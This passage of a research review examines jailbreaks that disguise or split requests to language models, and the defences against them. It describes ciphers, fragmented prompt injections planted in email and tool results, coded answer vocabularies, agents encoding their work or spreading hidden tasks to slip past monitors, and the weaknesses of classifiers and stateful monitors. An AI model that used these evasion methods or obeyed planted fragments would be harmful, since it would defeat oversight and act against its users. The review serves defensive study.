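| Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 17.5% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2.3% | 5.5% | 24.5% | 7.7% |

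More than half of the 7.7% average tax for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking comes from CloningScenarios. The model's average tax on the other four sets was 3.5%. The CloningScenarios result is also the least precise, because the set seems to have only 33 questions (the plain scores are all multiples of 1/33).

On that set, thinking made the jailbroken model more accurate but also raised the tax, because accuracy rose more on plain questions (from 75.8% to 97.0%) than on disguised ones (from 62.7% to 73.2%). But an attacker cares about the quality of the answer, not the size of the tax. On all five sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions.

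The tests may understate how much jailbreaks degrade answers to real requests. Some of the ten ways of asking used two messages, and the second gave the answer options in ordinary text. A model that had decoded only half of the question could use those options to guess what it was about, but real requests don't come with answer options. The questions were also harmless, so Zhu and colleagues had to assume that jailbreaks degrade answers to harmful questions by about the same amount.

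### What makes a disguise costly

For ciphers, much of the tax depends on whether the model can decode the question. Zhu and colleagues checked GPQA transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding a question and answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models lost almost no performance with simple, widely known encodings, but every model still lost a lot with a few elaborate ciphers. Role play and fake instructions had a much smaller tax, below 10% for every model stronger than Haiku.

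Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models would understand more kinds of disguise. These results support that prediction, at least for ciphers. The results don't show that larger models are more likely to comply, because the study measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak got past the model's safeguards. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past the classifiers that Anthropic uses in its products.

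The tax also rose with the amount of text a jailbreak added. The researchers ranked the jailbreaks by added length and by tax, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. They found no significant link between the tax and how unusual the text was, which they measured with perplexity (higher when a model is worse at predicting each next token). A long message in a repetitive code can therefore have a higher tax than a short one full of strange symbols.

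Accuracy generally fell more on reasoning problems than on recall problems. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each set required by comparing the models' best scores with their scores when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP, 7 on two other sets, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA. For Sonnet 4.5 and both Opus models, the sets ranked in nearly the same order by this gain as by tax. Haiku lost about a third of its accuracy on every set, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it.

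Decoding may use up capacity that the model needs for solving the problem. Giarrusso and colleagues proposed a similar "cognitive overload" for split requests, but as a way of preventing a refusal rather than spoiling the answer. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the idea, and five question sets are too few to establish the pattern. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking doesn't fit it well, since its tax was far higher on CloningScenarios than on GPQA. Length may explain the exception, because the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question and about 2,200 to a GPQA question.

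### Lyrics and chunks in the catalogue

None of the 28 jailbreaks uses song lyrics or verse. One, called "Disassembly-Reassembly", breaks the query into chunks of varying length, encodes them, and asks for the answer in an unusual format. Three others also break up or scatter the query. One hides the pieces in computer code, another spreads them over fake function calls, and the third scatters an encoded query through a long, unrelated document.

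Zhu and colleagues show the tax for each jailbreak only on a chart, so there are no exact figures for these four. They do report that Opus 4.5 could decode the query scattered through a document and Haiku 4.5 could not. Even exact figures wouldn't show the tax from splitting alone, because all four jailbreaks combine splitting with encoding, and three also add instructions meant to mislead the model.

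A strong model should have less trouble with a question that is split but not encoded, because the words are still readable and joining two halves of a sentence is easier than decoding every letter. But Yang and colleagues found a limit to how finely an attacker can split a question when they sent Gemini 1.5 Pro one word at a time. Nobody seems to have repeated that test on a 2026 model, so the limit may have changed.

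The jailbreak tax on lyrics is harder to predict. A verse request is usually much shorter than an encoded one and needs no decoding, which suggests a low tax. But all 28 jailbreaks in Anthropic's study used fixed templates or ciphers, which keep the original question intact or let the model recover it exactly, whereas a poem may leave out details. If a user wants to know how long to bake a 20-centimetre cake at high altitude, and the song mentions only a cake and a mountain, even a stronger model can't recover the size of the tin.

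According to Zhu and colleagues, the tax Nikolić and colleagues measured was near zero for some attacks but above 90% for attacks in which a language model rephrases the request, such as PAIR. Converting prompts to verse is also a kind of rephrasing, so its tax could be high too. The poetry studies counted harmful responses without checking whether the answers were correct, so they can't show how much verse reduces accuracy. Researchers could measure this by converting GPQA questions into songs and marking the answers. Until someone does, the low tax on Opus 4.6 shouldn't be taken as a result about lyrics.

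### Instructions scattered through documents

Indirect prompt injection, a different kind of attack, provides better evidence that recent models can rejoin plain-text chunks. Unlike in the jailbreaks described so far, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send messages or delete files.

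*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, which target a model's safety training, from prompt injections, which override the instructions of a user or application. Prompt injections work because the model fails to separate those instructions from text it is only supposed to read. The attacks can overlap, but a planted instruction doesn't have to ask for anything dangerous. For example, a bakery's owner may reasonably tell an agent to delete the old cake recipes, but the same instruction is an attack if a rival hides it in an email to the bakery.

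Under the rules that several AI companies publish, instructions in documents and tool results have no authority over a model. An agent that always followed this rule would ignore the instruction in the rival's email, whether whole or in pieces, without having to recognise it as harmful. A chatbot can't defend against jailbreaks this way, because users are supposed to give it instructions.

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested whether agents would reassemble and obey a planted instruction that had been split into two fragments. They placed the fragments in a long stretch of unrelated text and ended it with a cue to combine them, without mentioning what they were about. Whenever an attempt failed, one language model assessed how close the agent had come and another rewrote the fragments and the cue. Each search ran the agent up to 129 times.

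The September 2026 study covered seven models working with email, the code-sharing site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. For each model, the researchers tested 81 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, such as leaking or deleting data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the unauthorised action, which is a firmer test than asking a judge whether text sounds harmful.

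Share of the 81 combinations in which the search found a successful attack:

| Model | Whole instruction, no added text | Two fragments in one long text | Fragments in separate tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 96.3% |
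| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 47.6% |

The middle column is for tests with 8,000 tokens of unrelated text, and the last column is for tests with 16,000. In the 16,000-token tests, the researchers also repeated each fragment three times and added a hint that the agent should remember related information.

Splitting nearly doubled the average success rate, but the gain varied by model. GPT-4.1 already followed more than half of the whole instructions, and splitting them made almost no difference. Splitting helped most on models that usually ignored a whole instruction, such as Qwen. The main exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, where the split attack succeeded in only seven of 81 cases, and in none when the fragments were in separate tool results. On Ministral, another search method reached a success rate of 84% with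 the instruction in one piece, which was higher than the rate for two fragments in one long text but not for fragments in separate tool results.

The search had many tries at each combination, so these figures don't measure the chance that a single planted email would work. A fixed version of the split attack, with no search, succeeded only 5.1% of the time. The comparison between whole and split instructions is still fair, because both used the same search.

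Lee and colleagues also ran controls on the four models where splitting had helped most. Whole instructions succeeded 29% of the time with no added text and 25% with 8,000 tokens of it. Split instructions never succeeded without added text but succeeded 75% of the time with it. Fragments placed side by side may look suspicious. Similarly, GPT-4o was more likely to refuse when Yang and colleagues sent all the chunks in one message. But the controls covered 324 combinations, each with dozens of possible attempts, so a rate of exactly zero is surprising and worth replicating.

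Another control confirms that the agents were usually combining the fragments. The researchers took attacks that had worked and replaced one or both fragments with neutral text. The cue alone never worked, and the cue with one fragment worked 0% to 29% of the time, depending on the model, the setting and which fragment remained. In some cases, one fragment must have contained enough information for the agent to guess the rest.

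The study shows that several recent models can find two pieces of an instruction in thousands of tokens of other text, rejoin them and act on the result. It doesn't show that the same models would answer a forbidden question that a user had split up. An agent may follow a planted instruction because it mistakes the source for someone with authority, in which case its safety training isn't involved. The results also can't be used to calculate a jailbreak tax, although agents under attack still finished the user's original task about half the time.

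### Can a defender count on the tax?

An elaborate disguise might spoil the answer even if it gets past every safeguard, most plausibly on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a research agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in ordinary language, which a monitor could easily have caught. The researchers therefore told it to keep using the cipher throughout.

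The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The reduction ranged from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak that used no cipher. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. When given a cipher, the agent used it in only about 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher, so a monitor could still have read much of its work. Using the cipher in every turn might have increased the reduction, while a better-designed attack might have lowered it.

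The average tax also overstates the protection against attackers who can choose their method, because it includes elaborate ciphers that nobody would use if a simpler disguise worked. One automated attack in the study adds text before the question and leaves the question unchanged. Under that attack, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy. The most relevant figure for a developer is the tax on whichever jailbreak gets past the safeguards with the smallest loss of accuracy.

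Evidence from other developers' models is harder to interpret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 11 kinds of jailbreak, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11% to 19%. The three smaller models' share rose by about 21 percentage points on average, which implies that the average change for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

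Those three models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, which would be the most extreme form of the jailbreak tax. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have been robust, that they may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, or that the automated judges may have been wrong. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting harmless questions in the same disguises. A model that couldn't read them would give wrong answers, while one that recognised the disguise would refuse.

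Safeguards can still block an intact question. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried combinations of jailbreak techniques, some including encodings, on four leading models in July 2026. They found many that worked reliably in at least one dangerous subject on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Their results justify that advice for single questions, even though they tested only Claude models. A developer who wanted to rely on the tax for longer tasks would need to measure it for the particular model, disguise and task, and measure it again for each new model.

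## Defences against restyled and split requests

A strong model can often answer a disguised question almost as well as a plain one, so developers need a way to stop the answer. They can check a message before the model reads it, change how the model responds, check the answer as the model writes it, or track what a user asks over time. Each defence works with different text, which largely determines the disguises it can detect.

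### Filters that read one message

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical filter, which IBM released as a family of open models. It labels prompts and responses for harms such as violence and profanity, and also checks prompts for signs of a jailbreak. On tests of harmful content, its AUC was 0.871. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure covers harmful content in general, so the filter may do worse on disguised requests.

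Two details of the training data suggest why disguises are hard for such a filter. In the first round of labelling, three people labelled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs, but the researchers had kept only the first message of each conversation, so the set contained no requests split over several messages. A filter also can't easily learn a distinction that people disagree about, and the labellers agreed less about jailbreaks than about any other kind of harmful prompt, with an agreement score of 0.73, compared with at least 0.82 for the others.

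A good enough filter could recognise a harmful request written in verse, because the whole request is in one message. A split request is harder to catch for a filter that checks one message at a time, because each message contains only part of the request. Suppose a filter scores every message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. If a user splits a forbidden cake question into four messages that score 0.1 each, the filter lets all four through because it never scores the rejoined question, which would get 0.9.

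Combining the four scores still gives a result below the threshold. Their average is 0.1 and their sum is 0.4. If each score were an independent probability of harm, the chance that at least one message was harmful would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.1, but the filter would then block everyone else whose messages score 0.1.

Someone who sends four ordinary messages about a birthday party might get exactly the same scores as the user with the cake question. No rule based only on the scores could then tell the two users apart, so the filter has to join the text of the messages before scoring it.

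### Decoding and rejoining before the check

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) proposes a detector that prepares the text before judging it. One language model directs the work by writing and running code. The detector tidies the spacing, decodes anything that looks encoded and cuts the text into overlapping segments. Other models check the segments separately, and the first model combines their findings into a verdict. Cutting up the text stops a harmful sentence from being overlooked in a long document.

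Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, tested the detector on 400 attacks from AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreak prompts, and 200 harmless prompts. The detector caught 92.5% to 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0% to 2% of the harmless prompts, depending on which model did the checking. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, so real users might set off more false alarms. The detector also took up to three times as long as a single check.

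According to Shavit, most of the benefit comes from the procedure, because GPT-5.2 caught only 59.57% of attacks when it read each prompt once. No whole number of cases out of 400 gives 59.57%, so the baseline probably comes from a different set of attacks, which makes the comparison doubtful. Shavit also reports that GPT-5.2 flagged 1.67% of harmless prompts in the baseline test and that 100% of its flags were correct, but both can't be true of the same test.

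The detector might still miss the four chunks in the cake example, because chunks that score 0.1 have no warning signs. In Shavit's own example of a split attack, each segment has one, since one segment tells the model to ignore its instructions and another contains the harmful request. For the cake example, the directing model would have to rejoin the chunks and read the text itself, because none of the reports on individual chunks would indicate harm.

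Decoding is most useful against encodings, which have an exact plain version to recover. Verse has no exact plain version, but a defence could rewrite a song as a prose question and check that. An existing method called backtranslation, which Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *D-Judge*, works out what question the model's answer seems to respond to, then tests whether the model would refuse that question. For example, if a song about snow and a captive sun gets a cake recipe in reply, the recipe makes it obvious that the song asked how to make a cake. Shavit's tests didn't cover verse, so they can't show whether either approach would work for songs.

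### Training on the style that causes the problem

Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests across more styles. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training can make a model vulnerable to harmful requests in a particular style. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions. In some versions of the experiment, many of these instructions asked for answers as poems or lists. Training on poem requests made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests for poems, and training on list requests did the same for lists. The researchers suggest that a model learns to associate a style with harmlessness when it sees that style only in harmless requests.

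The SafeStyle defence adds to the training data a few examples of safe responses to harmful requests, in the same style as the rest of the data. The experiments used 50 such examples with 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows by how many percentage points training on poem requests changed the attack success rate for harmful poem requests.

| Model | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in poem style |
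|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Ordinary safety examples helped, but examples in poem style removed the whole increase on all three models and did little harm to the models' poetry. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers to harmless poem requests with GPT-4o's own, and measured how often the model won. With SafeStyle, the win rate rose by 13.0 points on Qwen, 16.6 on Llama and 8.9 on Gemma, compared with 11.4, 16.8 and 10.9 without safety examples. The extra examples don't make the model more expensive to run.

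Xiao and colleagues emphasise that only SafeStyle fully preserved safety on poems. Limiting how far training can change the first few tokens of an answer came very close, keeping the attack success rate within 0.6 points of where it started on every model. However, the models' poetry improved less with this method, by between 7.8 and 12.2 points.

The results for Shakespearean English were more mixed. SafeStyle lowered the attack success rate by 50.5 points on Qwen, 34.0 on Llama and 10.5 on Gemma. But Qwen improved by only 6.5 points on harmless Shakespearean requests, compared with 12.2 without safety examples.

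In all these tests, the user asked in plain words for a harmful answer in the form of a poem. The study therefore doesn't cover questions hidden in songs. A model that has learned to refuse a plain request for a harmful poem may still answer when the request itself is hidden in a ballad. The obvious way to extend the method would be to add safety examples with requests written in verse, preferably alongside harmless verse so that the model doesn't learn to refuse all poems.

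### Changing internal features

Steering can make a model refuse more without further training. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activations into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any token. They compared the features for a harmful request on its own with those for the same words inside a jailbreak. They then selected the features that consistently changed and shifted them back as the model answered. For example, if a role play around the cake question weakened a feature that normally accompanies refusal, the method would strengthen it again.

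The researchers selected the features using five jailbreaks that wrap extra text around a request. They then tested the method against other kinds of jailbreak, including payload splitting and PAIR, on four small open models. It balanced safety and usefulness better against these unseen attacks than two methods that steer the activations directly. This suggests that some jailbreaks change a model's features in similar ways even when they look different. But payload splitting was only one of seven unseen attacks in the main comparison, so the overall result doesn't show how well the method works against splitting.

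The correction takes almost no extra computation, because it only adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations. Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, though they mostly kept their general knowledge. This is a particular problem for poets, who may need exactly fourteen lines with a set rhyme scheme. The correction also applies to harmless requests, so it affects people who have never tried a jailbreak.

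The method can only select features using jailbreaks that contain the original request word for word, so it can't learn directly from poems that replace most of those words. The selected features did help against some attacks that reword the request.

### Reading the question and the answer together

In most splitting attacks, the model eventually writes the forbidden answer in full, so a defender who misses the request can still catch the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system from Anthropic with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updates its assessment with every token and can stop an answer partway through.

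The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. They had a language model generate examples from these rules, then translated and paraphrased the examples and inserted them into known jailbreaks. This trained the classifiers on many forms of the same request. Adding more kinds of transformations generally made the classifiers better at catching jailbreaks, as we would expect if safety measures fail on forms they don't cover.

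Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack an early version that was meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

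A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks held out of its training data from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

Classifiers that check inputs and outputs separately are vulnerable to disguises much like those in this report. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text. Attackers could also have the model answer in coded or metaphorical language that the output classifier couldn't interpret. For example, if a user tells the model to call flour "snow" and the oven "summer", the answer looks like a story about the weather to anyone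 who hasn't seen the question.

An exchange classifier can catch both restyled and split requests because it evaluates the answer together with the question. It uses the answer to interpret disguised words such as "snow", and it can often recognise a split request once the model starts combining the pieces. Cunningham and colleagues tested this approach and then reduced the computation it required. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

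| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

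The single exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the difference could easily be luck. Testers found two in 226,000 queries, and would have found about four at the separate classifiers' rate. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at that rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests.

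The systems that need less compute work in two stages. In the last of these systems, a probe first reads the activations that the guarded model has already computed, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag from the probe only leads to a closer check. Over a month of real traffic, the complete system would have refused about one request in 2,000.

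Most of the drop from the earlier paper's 0.38% refusal rate to this 0.05% came from changes other than reading whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two figures, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

Zhu and colleagues later tested their 28 jailbreaks against the exchange classifier that Anthropic was using in May 2026, applying each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts. The classifier blocked nearly every exchange for most of the jailbreaks, including most of the ciphers. A few jailbreaks often got through, so the classifier can't be the only defence.

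That is strong evidence that the defence works against most of the disguises in the catalogue, but it doesn't extend to songs, because none of the 28 jailbreaks used verse. The test also doesn't show whether the classifier recognised the harmful question or just the disguise, because Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Blocking verse in the same way would inconvenience far more people, since very few use elaborate ciphers.

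### Following a series of requests

An exchange classifier has much less evidence to use against decomposition, where every question and answer may be harmless on its own. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can gain this way. They wrote 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refused and small open models usually got wrong. A small model then used decomposition to get help from a stronger one, as in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*.

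With GPT-5 as the stronger model, direct questions got the right answer 1.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak and 50.6% for the best version of decomposition. The 1.3% is an unfair baseline because refusals counted as wrong answers. But the small model alone did no better than guessing, so the attacker still gained a lot. Most of the simpler questions also looked more like ordinary biology than like jailbreaks to a small model, which explains why filters that read one prompt at a time had trouble with them.

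Brown and colleagues recommend stateful defences, which keep a record of each user's questions and answers and block the user if evidence of misuse builds up. In the cake example, a question about cocoa would mean little by itself, but the monitor could connect it with earlier questions about flour, tins and oven temperatures. The researchers call their early results promising.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) examined whether such monitors raise the alarm in time. They tested 17 versions on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. The split harmful requests had three to 13 steps, usually about seven. Some monitors judged the words in the conversation, like an earlier design by Chen and colleagues that assesses the combined purpose of all the requests so far. Others judged what the agent was doing.

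The monitors that judged actions did well at separating harmful decompositions from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.95. But a monitor can get a high AUC even if it raises the alarm after the attack has succeeded. Pramod and colleagues therefore checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. An earlier alarm would interrupt legitimate work, and a later one couldn't prevent harm such as a sent email or a stolen file. All the monitors did poorly on this timing test for decomposition, even though the period between the two points typically lasted ten messages.

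The records were partly artificial, because one language model wrote both the agents' messages and the results from their tools. The agents also carried out the attackers' goals themselves. If a user instead collects harmless facts from a chatbot and combines them for a harmful purpose offline, the conversation never contains a harmful action for the monitor to detect.

Longer records don't necessarily help either. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues on coding agents that spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that were simply given more history failed to catch these agents, and only one that tracked growing suspicion succeeded.

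In many attacks that develop over several messages, a program scores each answer and uses the score to choose the next question. Gong and colleagues' defence rewords the answers so that they keep their meaning but mislead the program. In tests, this lowered the success rates of five such attacks. It would do little against someone who follows a fixed plan, such as sending the four chunks of a question in order. It could also spoil a harmless poem, because rewording can lose the rhythm even when it keeps the meaning.

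A monitor that tracks requests by account can miss a harmful request split across several accounts. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account, but they acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts. To take a harmless example, ten questions about baking from ten accounts look like questions from ten different people. A provider could look for patterns across users, but many unrelated people ask about cocoa on the same day, which makes one person's split questions hard to pick out.

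Split requests are harder to detect when the attacker sends the parts to chatbots from different companies. No company then has the full record unless they share data about their users. If the attacker uses their own model to plan the questions, no provider sees the plan either.

### False alarms for poets and songwriters

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when it flags a request, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

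The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate fell to 0.05%, the same detector would wrongly flag about 50 requests, and 64% of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues allowed a rate of up to 10% when they measured how many attacks their monitors caught. At 10%, only about 1% of flags would be correct, even if the detector caught every attack. That might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second, more careful check, but it would be a terrible basis for refusing people or closing their accounts.

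A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can also have a much higher rate for poets. If 1% of all requests involve verse, and a classifier wrongly blocks 3% of those but only 0.02% of everything else, its overall false-alarm rate is still about 0.05%. Anthropic's refusal rates are averages over all traffic, so they can't rule this out. Sharma and colleagues' chemistry results show that one group of users can get noticeably more refusals than the average suggests.

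The risk to songwriters also depends on what a filter is designed to detect. A classifier for weapons information is unlikely to block a murder ballad, but a broader filter might. Padhi and colleagues give a request for swear words to use on an annoying neighbour as an example of a harmful prompt. One of their examples of a harmful response comes from a question about a film character, who decides to kill a witness. By that standard, many rap lyrics and folk songs would also count as harmful.

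Monitors that follow a user over time could raise the most false alarms for people with long creative projects. A songwriter working on an album about a poisoner might ask dozens of related questions, and each would make the songwriter look more suspicious. If every request had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 requests would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At 0.05%, it would be about 2.5%. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a classifier that misreads one song about poison is likely to misread the next, so the monitor may repeatedly flag the same few writers.
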